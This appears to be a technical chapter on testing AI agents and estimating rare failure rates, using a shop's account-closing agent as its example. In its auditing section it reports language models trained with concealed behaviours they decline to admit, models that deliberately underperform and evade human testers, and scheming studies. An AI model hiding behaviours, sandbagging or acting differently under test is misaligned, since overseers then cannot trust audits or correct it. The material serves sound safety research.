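Bayesian methods use what engineers know about a system before the test, which the rule of three ignores. The engineers begin with a prior, which is their estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is. They then give more weight to the rates that would make the test results likely. The result is the probability that the system's failure rate is within its limit.

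How much testing a safety claim needs depends heavily on the observer's prior belief about the system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who starts with no knowledge about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only a 50:50 chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer who expects a million hours without a failure after such a short test must have more or less believed that before the test began.

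Engineers could base a prior on the safeguards in the design, tests of individual components, or experience with similar systems. Past success helps less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has worked all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If a team's last eight agents all stayed within their limits, the ninth would have a 90% chance of doing the same, but only if it resembles the others.

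*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that it is also unrealistic to expect anyone to know the complete prior. An engineer may be able to say how likely the failure rate is to be below one in a million, but not how likely it is to lie between two and three in a million. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two such statements and fills in the rest of the prior with whatever would make the system look worst.

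Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the shop's agent fails in no more than one conversation in a million, and can say nothing about the other 1%. Bishop and colleagues treat the worst case as an agent that fails exactly once in a million conversations if the engineer is right and every time if the engineer is wrong. The chance that it fails in the next conversation is then:

0.01 + 0.000001 − (0.01 × 0.000001) ≈ 1 in 100

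Before any testing, the engineer's 99% confidence in a very strict limit therefore supports only a very loose one. Testing quickly improves the result, because the first conversation would expose an agent that always failed. After 10,000 representative conversations without a failure, the same worst-case reasoning gives a chance of failure of about 1.4 in a million. The rule of three would give a much looser limit of 3 in 10,000 from the same conversations. Most of the difference comes from the engineer's opinion, so a reviewer should examine the reasons for the 99% at least as carefully as the test results.

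Zhao and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars to use what developers know before road testing without being too optimistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied it to Kalra and Paddock's estimate and found that 69 million miles without a death could be enough, instead of 275 million. This figure assumes an assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars cause deaths at a hundredth of the allowed rate. The method no longer reduces the miles needed if deaths occur during testing. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives, probably because so many deaths contradict the favorable belief and leave only the worst-case assumptions.

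One of the researchers defended the approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list. The researcher argued that nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions, so it makes little sense to judge the car by its mileage alone, but conceded that strong claims are still hard to prove. Researchers have since tried to relax the requirement that the system never change. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they can now count some of a vehicle's safe operation before a software change as evidence about the changed vehicle, if they have grounds to believe the change was an improvement. The shop would need similar grounds for every edit to its agent's instructions, and language models often respond to edits unexpectedly.

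Developers can also design a system so that each part needs less testing. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's work describes a system with two channels, a complex one that does the normal work and a very simple one that only puts the system into a safe state. Engineers test the complex channel until they can claim that it fails dangerously no more than once in 1,000 demands. They then examine the simple channel closely enough to argue that it has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of containing any flaw. If the two were independent, the system would fail at most once in a million demands. The chapter adds one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, which brings the total to about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system to that level would take about 270,000 demands without a failure.

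The shop could pair its agent with a short program that refuses to close an account unless the customer has typed that account's number. This would protect a customer who has two accounts and says only "my old account." It wouldn't stop an impostor with a stolen password, who could read the number on the account page and get past both the agent and the program.

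## Searching for failures before release

Ordinary testing would take about 3 million conversations to support the shop's limit, and the agent would handle nearly all of them without trouble. Engineers who want to find and fix faults therefore look where faults are likely. They simulate difficult customers, break the agent's tools on purpose and keep varying the test cases that come closest to causing harm.

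A single failure found this way proves that the agent can close the wrong account, and the record usually shows how it happened. The test results don't give a failure rate for real use, because the testers chose the conversations for their difficulty. An agent that fails in 20 of 1,000 such conversations doesn't necessarily fail in 2% of real ones. If it fails in none, the rule of three doesn't apply, because it requires tests that match real use. The agent may be safe, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. To estimate the rate, the testers also need to know how often similar conversations occur in real use.

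### Testing without knowing the right answer

Property-based testing starts with a rule that should hold in every conversation, such as "the agent never closes an account before the customer confirms." A program generates random conversations, varying the number of accounts, the customer's messages and the tool's replies, and checks the rule each time. When the agent breaks the rule, the program simplifies the conversation step by step while the failure persists. A 14-message conversation with three accounts and two timeouts might shrink to four messages and one timeout, which is much easier to diagnose. Because a language model's replies vary, the program has to run each simplified version several times to check whether the failure is gone.

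A program can check that rule from the tool log, but the log doesn't show which account the customer meant. Metamorphic testing gets around this by comparing outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication between inputs and outputs:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For the shop, x₁ and x₂ are two conversations, and f(x) is the number of the account the agent tries to close. The input relation is that both customers have the same accounts and make the same request, but their names or wording differ. The output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂), meaning the agent tries to close the same account both times.

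The table shows what the shop might find if it ran three versions of a conversation 20 times each on a copy of its database. The simulated customer has a personal account ending in 4417 and a work account ending in 9032.

| Version | Name | Request | Account selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Emma Clark | "Please close the account from my last job" | 9032 in all 20 runs |
| New name | Ngozi Okafor | Same as the original | 9032 in all 20 runs |
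| New wording | Emma Clark | "I've left that job, so get rid of the account I had there" | 9032 in 12 runs, 4417 in 8 |

The new wording breaks the relation, and the program can detect this even if nobody has labeled the right account. If it had run each version only once, it would have missed the fault 60% of the time.

Changing the name or wording won't expose an agent that always picks the first account on the list. To catch that, the shop could add a second relation that reverses the list. If the agent then selects the other account, the shop knows the agent is going by its order and not by what the customer said.

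Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and turned 36 of them into automatic tests. They ran 561,267 tests on three models, including GPT-4, and on average 18% violated the relation being tested. When they checked 937 of these violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. They attributed most of the false alarms to the method, since it is hard to alter a text automatically and be sure the right answer stays the same. Comparing answers with human labels exposed more faults, but the metamorphic tests needed no labels and found some faults that the comparison missed. The models are now old, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, still calls the use of this method on language models "unexpectedly underexplored."

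### Damaged inputs and unusual combinations

Fuzzing starts with valid inputs and damages them at random, for example by deleting characters or inserting enormous numbers. The fuzzer saves any input that makes the program crash or hang. Many fuzzers also save inputs that reach code no earlier input reached, and damage those further. The method suits the ordinary software around a model. In the shop, fuzzing might reveal that an apostrophe in a surname makes the lookup tool return an empty record. Fuzzing is less useful on the model itself, because a model that picks the wrong account doesn't crash. A team that fuzzes the whole agent needs a grader to recognize failures.

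Combinatorial testing looks for failures that occur only when several conditions coincide. The shop might list ten conditions that can each be present or absent, including a long pause, a shared account and a timeout in the lookup tool. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conversations, so testers often test only every combination of any three conditions. There are 120 ways to choose three conditions from ten and eight ways to set each three, which makes 960 combinations. Each conversation covers 120 of them, so 13 well-chosen conversations are enough to cover them all.

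At least one of the 13 conversations would combine the long pause, the shared account and the timeout, which would occur together in only about one in a million real conversations. The agent might still handle that combination correctly most of the time, so the shop should run each conversation repeatedly. The shop could also miss a failure that requires four conditions or depends on one nobody listed.

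### Searching a simulator for the likeliest failure

In a vehicle or an aircraft, failures often develop through a sequence of events, and there are far too many possible sequences to list. Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to search for the dangerous ones. A program controls the system's surroundings, such as the weather, sensor noise or other vehicles, and learns by trial and error how to make the system fail. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the program earns a reward for causing a failure and for getting there through likely events. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the goal as:

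maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the disturbance the program chooses, E is the set of failures, and P is the probability of the whole sequence. Without P, the program could make any car crash by having a crowd of pedestrians run at it.

In the shop, one route to a wrongful closure might require a long pause, a shared account and a timeout, a one-in-a-million combination. Another might require a customer with two accounts (1% of customers) who says only "my old account" (5% of those), or 1 in 2,000 overall. The search would favor the second route, and the shop should fix it first. The agent's total failure rate could be higher than 1 in 2,000, because there may be many other routes.

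*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recounts one of the best-known uses of the method, in which engineers testing a prototype collision-avoidance system searched for the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision. Realistic simulators take a lot of computation to run, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched a simpler simulator first and used the results to guide the search in the detailed one. In their case studies, this took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start.

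The search can also waste effort. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that it tends to find crashes the car couldn't have avoided, and the same types of crash repeatedly. They built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures. A team without such knowledge could collect thousands of failures and still learn about only a few faults.

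In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to test an automated one. Dangerous events are rare in normal traffic, so most driving data teaches a learning program little about them. The team removed the uneventful moments from the training data, and the simulated cars learned from the rest when to make a dangerous maneuver. The researchers then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding the simulated cars to what it sensed. They reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, so a test that would normally take a million miles would take at most a thousand.

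Other researchers have built on this approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) tackles the same shortage of dangerous moments by giving the learning program frequent signals about risk. All of these methods rely on simulated traffic, so they won't find crashes caused by real drivers cutting in or braking in ways the simulation doesn't include.

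### Human red teams and AI auditors

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail. The shop could give its red team a test copy of the agent, several accounts and the goal of getting an account closed against its holder's wishes. The team would read the agent's replies, form theories about its weaknesses and test them, then hand over transcripts of the attacks that worked. People can come up with attacks that aren't on any list of conditions, but red teaming is slow and expensive.

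Human testers also miss things. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and three of four human teams discovered it. In another, testers who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments and points out that researchers can't repeat such an exercise with people who already know the answer.

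AI agents can repeat the search for failures as often as the budget allows. With the auditing tool Petri, a developer describes a scenario, and an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Petri then scores the transcripts for concerning behavior. A similar tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behavior in depth. The shop could ask the auditor model to play a customer who confirms a closure and then has second thoughts.

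Sheshadri and colleagues planted faults in a language model to measure how many an auditing agent would miss. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it would usually not admit to. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. They ran the agent 16 times on each version with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

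The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the tested model to continue as plain text. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on the versions hardest to audit.

The agent reliably found behaviors that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, but often missed ones that appear only when triggered. One model criticized AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws, and the agent identified this by chat in 1 of 16 runs. The agent also misread good evidence from Petri, whose summaries described a model that became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent mistook this for sycophancy. Access to Petri's summaries reduced the agent's overall success to 30.9%, partly because it spent time on theories drawn from them and asked the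 model fewer questions of its own.

These results show how little a clean audit may prove. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior of this kind. The engineer runs the chat-only agent once, checks its ten guesses and finds that all of them are wrong. The chance that the model has such a behavior is then:

(0.10 × 0.645) ÷ (0.10 × 0.645 + 0.90) ≈ 6.7%

Running the agent again would help less than the formula implies, because it tends to miss the same behaviors every time. A stronger model would probably make a better auditor, but Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise during normal training. The misses are especially worrying for rare harms because these also often depend on an unusual trigger.

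An auditor model may also refuse to play a criminal, or do it badly. *ANCHOR* (2026) argues that this makes estimates of the risk of catastrophic misuse too low, and proposes auditors that play malicious users in scenarios based on real cases. An auditor that won't impersonate a thief with a stolen password would leave one of the shop's main dangers untested. The tested model may also recognize that the scenario is artificial.

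### Testing the configuration that customers use

Automated testers usually reach a model through its API, the interface for software developers, while most people use a website or an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters. An AI model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through ChatGPT's website and half through the API. Two research assistants graded every reply.

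ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so testers can't adjust API results by a fixed amount. One API model reversed its behavior between two tests two months apart. The graders agreed only moderately with each other, but the main results held whichever grader was used.

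The gap also appears outside conversations about delusions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the website, within seconds of each other. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and for ChatGPT the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's instructions and settings to resemble the website's didn't reliably close it. The companies don't generally reveal which exact version answers on their websites, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

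This problem led to a public disagreement around the November 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, and ChatGPT to one in ten.

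NPR reported in November that, according to Anthropic, some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation was plausible, because some of its election safeguards are part of the website, not the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes instructions that accompany every Claude.ai conversation and a banner on the site that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Claude can also look up current information, but only when web search is on. OpenAI has also built voting information from Democracy Works into ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

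The web comparison is a strong reply if it covered the same questions at about the same time. But the right test also depends on which failure people care about. A banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in Claude's answer, but it may lead a voter to check the date. Testers can count wrong answers from the text alone, but they need the whole page to count misled voters. This difficulty was already known in 2024, when about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces. According to a Las Vegas Sun article about that test, these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the websites.

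The shop should therefore test its agent through the page customers use, with the same instructions, tools, memory settings and runtime checks, but connected to a copy of the account database. It should record the configuration with every result. It can also test the agent with the runtime checks switched off to find out how much the checks contribute, as long as it reports those results separately.

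### What a mathematical proof covers

When formal verification succeeds, it rules out a failure in every case the engineers have modeled, including cases no tester would think of. The engineers write the property they want in mathematical notation, along with a model of the component and its surroundings. A program called a model checker can then examine every state the model can reach. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the steps that lead there. Alternatively, engineers can write a mathematical proof and have a program check each step.

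Formal proof works best for small components with exact specifications. In 2009, researchers proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, matched their specification. The project took about 20 person-years. The researchers assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly. Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks, including experimental aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each.

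One obstacle is the size of large language models, which have billions of parameters. Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would also need an exact definition of when a customer really wants to close an account.

The shop's short program that refuses to close an account unless the customer has typed the account's number is a better candidate for proof. Engineers could prove that this program never passes on a command to close an account unless that account's number appears in the customer's messages from that session. The proof would hold whatever the agent wrote, so the shop could replace the language model without redoing the proof.

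The proof wouldn't rule out an impostor, because the property doesn't cover who is typing. The proof would also depend on the engineers' model of the shop's other software. If they assumed that every closure goes through the program, but a nightly cleanup job deleted inactive accounts directly from the database, customers could still lose accounts they wanted to keep.

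## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe directly

A search may reveal how the shop's agent closes the wrong account, but not how often it will happen to customers. Counting failures in ordinary conversations would give the rate, but by the rule of three the shop would need millions of conversations. Smaller tests usually end with no failures, and as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, a count of zero doesn't provide an estimate of the rate. They cite a study of scheming in which one model showed no sign of a targeted behavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 900 on the behavior's rate.

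Statisticians have three main ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer samples. Importance sampling uses a version of the system altered to fail more often, then corrects the estimate for the change. Splitting reaches the failure through a chain of less rare steps. Extrapolation measures how likely each test input is to cause a failure, then uses the inputs with the highest probabilities to project to a much larger number of inputs. All three depend on assumptions about where the failures are, and researchers have mostly checked those assumptions on failures common enough to count.

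### One prompt or all of them

To find the failure rate on one fixed prompt, the shop could save a conversation at the point where a customer with two accounts writes "close my old account," let the agent reply to it thousands of times, and measure how often it picks the wrong account. The shop's limit concerns a different rate, which is the average over all the conversations that customers bring:

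overall rate = Σ (share of conversations of type c) × (failure rate on type c)

Most of the methods below estimate the failure rate on a single prompt, which can differ greatly from the rate on a closely related prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The open model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes in an estimated one in a million tries. One rewording, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread," raised the estimate to 19%.

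The shop could also measure every test conversation perfectly and still get the overall failure rate wrong, because a small random sample would probably contain none of the rare situations in which the agent fails. Replaying recorded conversations provides a realistic mix, but the sample still has to be large enough to include those situations.

### Importance sampling

Testers start by making an altered version of the model that fails often. They draw k replies from it, grade each one, and give every failure a weight. The weight is the probability that the original model would write that exact reply, divided by the probability that the altered model would. Testers get both numbers by running the same reply through each model and multiplying the probabilities of its words. The estimate is:

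estimated rate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a reply, h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the reply's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the agent picks the wrong account in 1 of every 10,000 replies to the saved conversation. A sample of 500 replies from this agent would contain no failures 95% of the time. An altered agent picks the wrong account in 100 of 500 replies, and the original agent is 0.0005 times as likely to produce each of those 100 replies. Weighting each failure by 0.0005 gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, the true rate. In practice, the weights vary from reply to reply, and the more they vary, the noisier the estimate.

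Angell and colleagues altered their models by steering them. They averaged a model's internal activity over a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, then added the difference to its internal activity as it generated text. Steering a model too strongly produces failures unlike the original model's, which makes the importance weights vary widely. To limit this, the researchers could blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few words. They used a trial batch to choose the settings likely to produce the least noise.

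Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew each word at random according to its probability, with 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Importance sampling matched the direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The direct counts are a weak check on rates that low, because 10,000 replies would contain only about one failure.

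### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

Suppose the agent can fail on the saved conversation in two ways. In 2 of every 100,000 replies it picks the first account on the list, and in 8 of every 100,000 it misreads an account number. Steering raises the rate of the first error to 20% of replies but lowers the rate of the second to 1 in 100,000. A batch of 500 altered replies will usually contain about 100 cases of the first error and none of the second. The estimate comes to 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate.

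The second error appears in about one in 200 batches. The original agent is eight times as likely to make it, so it gets a weight of 8, and the estimate rises to 1.6%, which is 160 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low. The low estimates look reliable because each is based on about a hundred failures.

Long replies make this worse because the weight is the product of the ratios for all the words. If the two models' probabilities differed by 2% on every word, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 500-word reply would be 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this by retraining the altered model instead of steering it. The training pushes the model toward the failure while holding it close to the original, and they adjust the balance between the two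 whenever a few samples start to dominate the weights.

Their method needs no examples of the failure, only a smooth signal of how close the model is to producing it. They tried it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the appearance of particular words at rates below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training it requires. However, these models were small and the events were easy to check. It would be much harder to write a smooth signal of how close a model is to, for example, closing the wrong account.

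### Amplifying a failure and projecting back

A developer that has trained a model to avoid a failure usually still has the version from before that training. ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, uses the difference between the two. For each possible next word, it calculates:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. α = −1 gives the trained model and α = 0 gives the earlier one. Values above 0 go further in the opposite direction from the training, which usually makes the failure more common.

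In one example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. Measuring the original and trained models' failure rates by direct counting took a few hundred thousand attempts.

ALE estimates the rate at the original setting by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a straight line:

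P(β) = P(α*) × exp[s × (β − α*)]

Here α* is the setting where the testers measured the failure rate, β is the setting where they want to estimate it, and s is the slope. ALE calculates the slope from the word probabilities of the failures in a single batch, so the testers don't have to measure the failure rate at several settings. To choose α*, ALE first checks how far the altered model's output has moved from the earlier model's at several settings, without grading any replies.

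If the shop's agent failed in 12% of replies at α = 4 and the slope were 2, its failure rate after training would be 0.12 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 5 in a million. With a slope of 1.8, it would be about 15 in a million. A 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of almost three because the projection extends so far.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's straight-line projection with direct counts for 41 rates, and 37 of the estimates came within a factor of three. The projection estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 graded samples per batch, plus the ungraded scan. As a cross-check, the researchers also calculated an importance-sampling estimate from each batch, but on some coding tasks it collapsed in the way described above.

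In one task, the trained model failed about 1.2 times in 10,000, but none of its failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures, and importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low. In another task, its estimate was 11 times higher than the direct count, though that count was based on only five failures. The projections from the same batches were within about 30% of the direct counts.

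The projection also had large errors, including one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling was usually more accurate when the amplified model produced nearly all of the original's kinds of failure. Testers can't tell in advance whether it will, because checking requires the direct count they are trying to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but a small gap is weak evidence that they are accurate. In the case where the projection was eight times too low, importance sampling was also far too low.

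*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* presented an earlier version of the idea in May 2026. Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse, measured how often several blends complied with harmful requests, and extended the line through those measurements to estimate the original model's rate. The 30-fold reduction in rollouts applies to separating requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would never answer, which is easier than estimating each rate. Their method beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling they tested drew directly from the modified model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

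### Splitting a rare failure into steps

In splitting, testers choose a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure and mark several levels along the way, with failure as the last. They multiply the chances of getting from each level to the next:

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(L_K given L_K₋₁)

For the shop, the first level might be that the agent finds two accounts and doesn't ask which one the customer means. The second is that it selects the wrong one, and the last is that the customer confirms without noticing. The shop simulates 1,000 conversations, and 10 reach the first level. It makes 1,000 copies of those 10 and lets them continue, and 20 reach the second. It copies those in the same way, and 5 end in a wrongful closure:

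(10 ÷ 1,000) × (20 ÷ 1,000) × (5 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in a million

The shop has run 3,000 conversations or parts of conversations instead of millions. The estimate is rougher than you would expect from these counts, because all five failures descend from the same 10 conversations. It also leaves out failures that don't pass through the first level. For example, an impostor with a stolen password could get a customer's only account closed that way.

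Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a related method from physics that allows for other routes. It tracks many partly written replies at once, each with a weight, and the weights add up to one. At regular checkpoints it groups replies that seem about equally likely to end in failure, then copies some and drops others so that every group has about the same number. The total weight of each group stays the same. At the end, the estimated failure rate is the combined weight of the replies that failed:

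estimated rate = Σ wᵢ × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the shop starts with 1,000 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.001. Ten of them look dangerous, with a combined weight of 0.01. After regrouping, there are 500 dangerous-looking replies with a weight of 0.00002 each and 500 harmless-looking ones with a weight of 0.00198 each. If five of the dangerous-looking replies end in failure, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

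All the text still comes from the original model, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the testers group the replies. But a bad grouping makes the estimate very noisy. A single failure among the harmless-looking replies would add 0.00198 to it, nearly 20 times the rate just calculated, while most runs would miss such failures.

The researchers estimated how often a tiny story-writing model would continue a child's story with something toxic. A direct count of about a million stories found 13 toxic ones, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Grouping partial stories by how toxic they already looked was less efficient than direct sampling, because the opening words of a story rarely reveal how it will end. The best method grouped early text by the model's internal activity and switched to the toxicity score later. With a budget of 14,336 samples, it was only about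 twice as efficient as direct sampling.

Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. Its estimates varied more from run to run than direct sampling with the same budget would have, so the savings one team reports may not carry over to another model and kind of failure.

Splitting has an advantage if the definition of a failure changes later. When the researchers lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure and reused their old samples, the importance-sampling estimates fell as much as 58% below the direct count, while the splitting estimates from the better groupings stayed within about 2% of it. The altered model's outputs were concentrated on failures that met the original definition, so they seldom included the newly counted cases. The shop might well have this problem if it later decided to count accounts that staff could only partly restore.

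### Extrapolating from the worst cases

To extrapolate, a developer first measures the chance of failure on each prompt in a test set. Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these chances grow predictably as the number of prompts increases, so the developer can forecast the highest chance of failure in a much larger set.

They first convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

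ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes, holds that the maximum of many random values usually follows one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel curve with location μ and scale β, the share of scores above ψ is:

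S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

Far out in the tail, e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. Taking logarithms then leaves a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β = aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the score that one prompt in n would exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

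Suppose the shop measures the failure probability on 1,000 test conversations. The line through its ten highest scores gives a failure probability of one in a million for the worst conversation in 100, and one in 1,000 for the worst in 1,000, so a is about −3.32 and b is about −13.33. For 100,000 conversations, Q is about −0.55, which converts back to a failure probability of 18%. The shop would therefore expect its agent to fail nearly one time in five on the worst of those conversations, although no test conversation had a failure probability close to that.

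The line can also be used to estimate the overall failure rate. Adding up the forecast probabilities for all 100,000 conversations gives about 1.3 expected failures, or 13 per million, well above the shop's limit.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Anthropic models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst query, including ones from smaller test sets, 72% came within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

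For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses the same dangerous advice worded differently. In a smaller test, they counted any reply containing a telltale keyword, which meant sampling each query at least 100 times. The forecasts still worked fairly well. But the researchers always drew the test queries and the larger set from the same source, and they didn't study what happens when users change their behavior.

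### Why the forecasts are usually too high, and when they are too low

Two assumptions have to hold for the forecast to be accurate. The tail must really be close to a straight line, and the test set must be large enough to reach that part of it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out what happens when each one fails. They divide the error, meaning the forecast minus the true worst score, into parts:

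error = rank term + curvature term − missing-type term + remainder

The rank term arises because the forecast line is fitted to a few top scores in a small sample, then compared with the single worst score in a large one. It is positive on average for almost any number of scores and extrapolation factor a tester would choose, including ten scores and a hundredfold extrapolation. The curvature term depends on the model. If very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, it raises the forecast further, and if they are more common, it cancels some of the rank term. Forecasts are therefore usually too high, which is safer than too low because an overestimate may delay a release but won't hide a danger.

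The missing-type term can reverse this when a rare and dangerous type of input is absent from the test set but present in real use. Suppose impostors with stolen passwords account for 1 in 2,000 of the shop's conversations. A test set of 1,000 conversations would have a 61% chance of containing no impostors, while 100,000 real conversations would include about 50. A line fitted only to honest customers would not account for impostors, so the forecast could be far too low.

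Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately built tests in which dangerous inputs were rare. They trained a program to cross a small grid to reach a goal, and filled 0.15% of the grids with traps. A test set of 100 grids would usually contain no trapped ones, but a set of 2,000 would contain three on average. They also gave a language model a secret password, along with a few rare prompts designed to extract it. In one illustration, the forecast implied a 35% chance that the worst prompt would leak the password, but the true chance was 93%.

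They then trained the models to make their own worst failures easier to forecast. At first this often made the models more predictable by making them fail more, so the researchers blocked any training step that would raise a risk. With that restriction, the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell about 60-fold for the small language model (0.6 billion parameters), and its worst leaks became much less likely. This training can only help with types of failure that appear in the training data, so the shop would still have to think of impostors before it could train against them.

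The forecast is the score that one prompt in n exceeds on average, not an upper limit. Even if the line is perfect, the worst of n prompts will score above the forecast about 63% of the time.

### Judging the estimators

Researchers test an estimator by comparing its estimates with known rates, and the result depends on how they score the errors. If the true rate is one in a million, squared error gives the same penalty to an estimate of zero as to an estimate of two in a million. Error measured on a logarithmic scale gives a tenfold mistake the same penalty at every rate, but the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and some importance-sampling methods often return zero.

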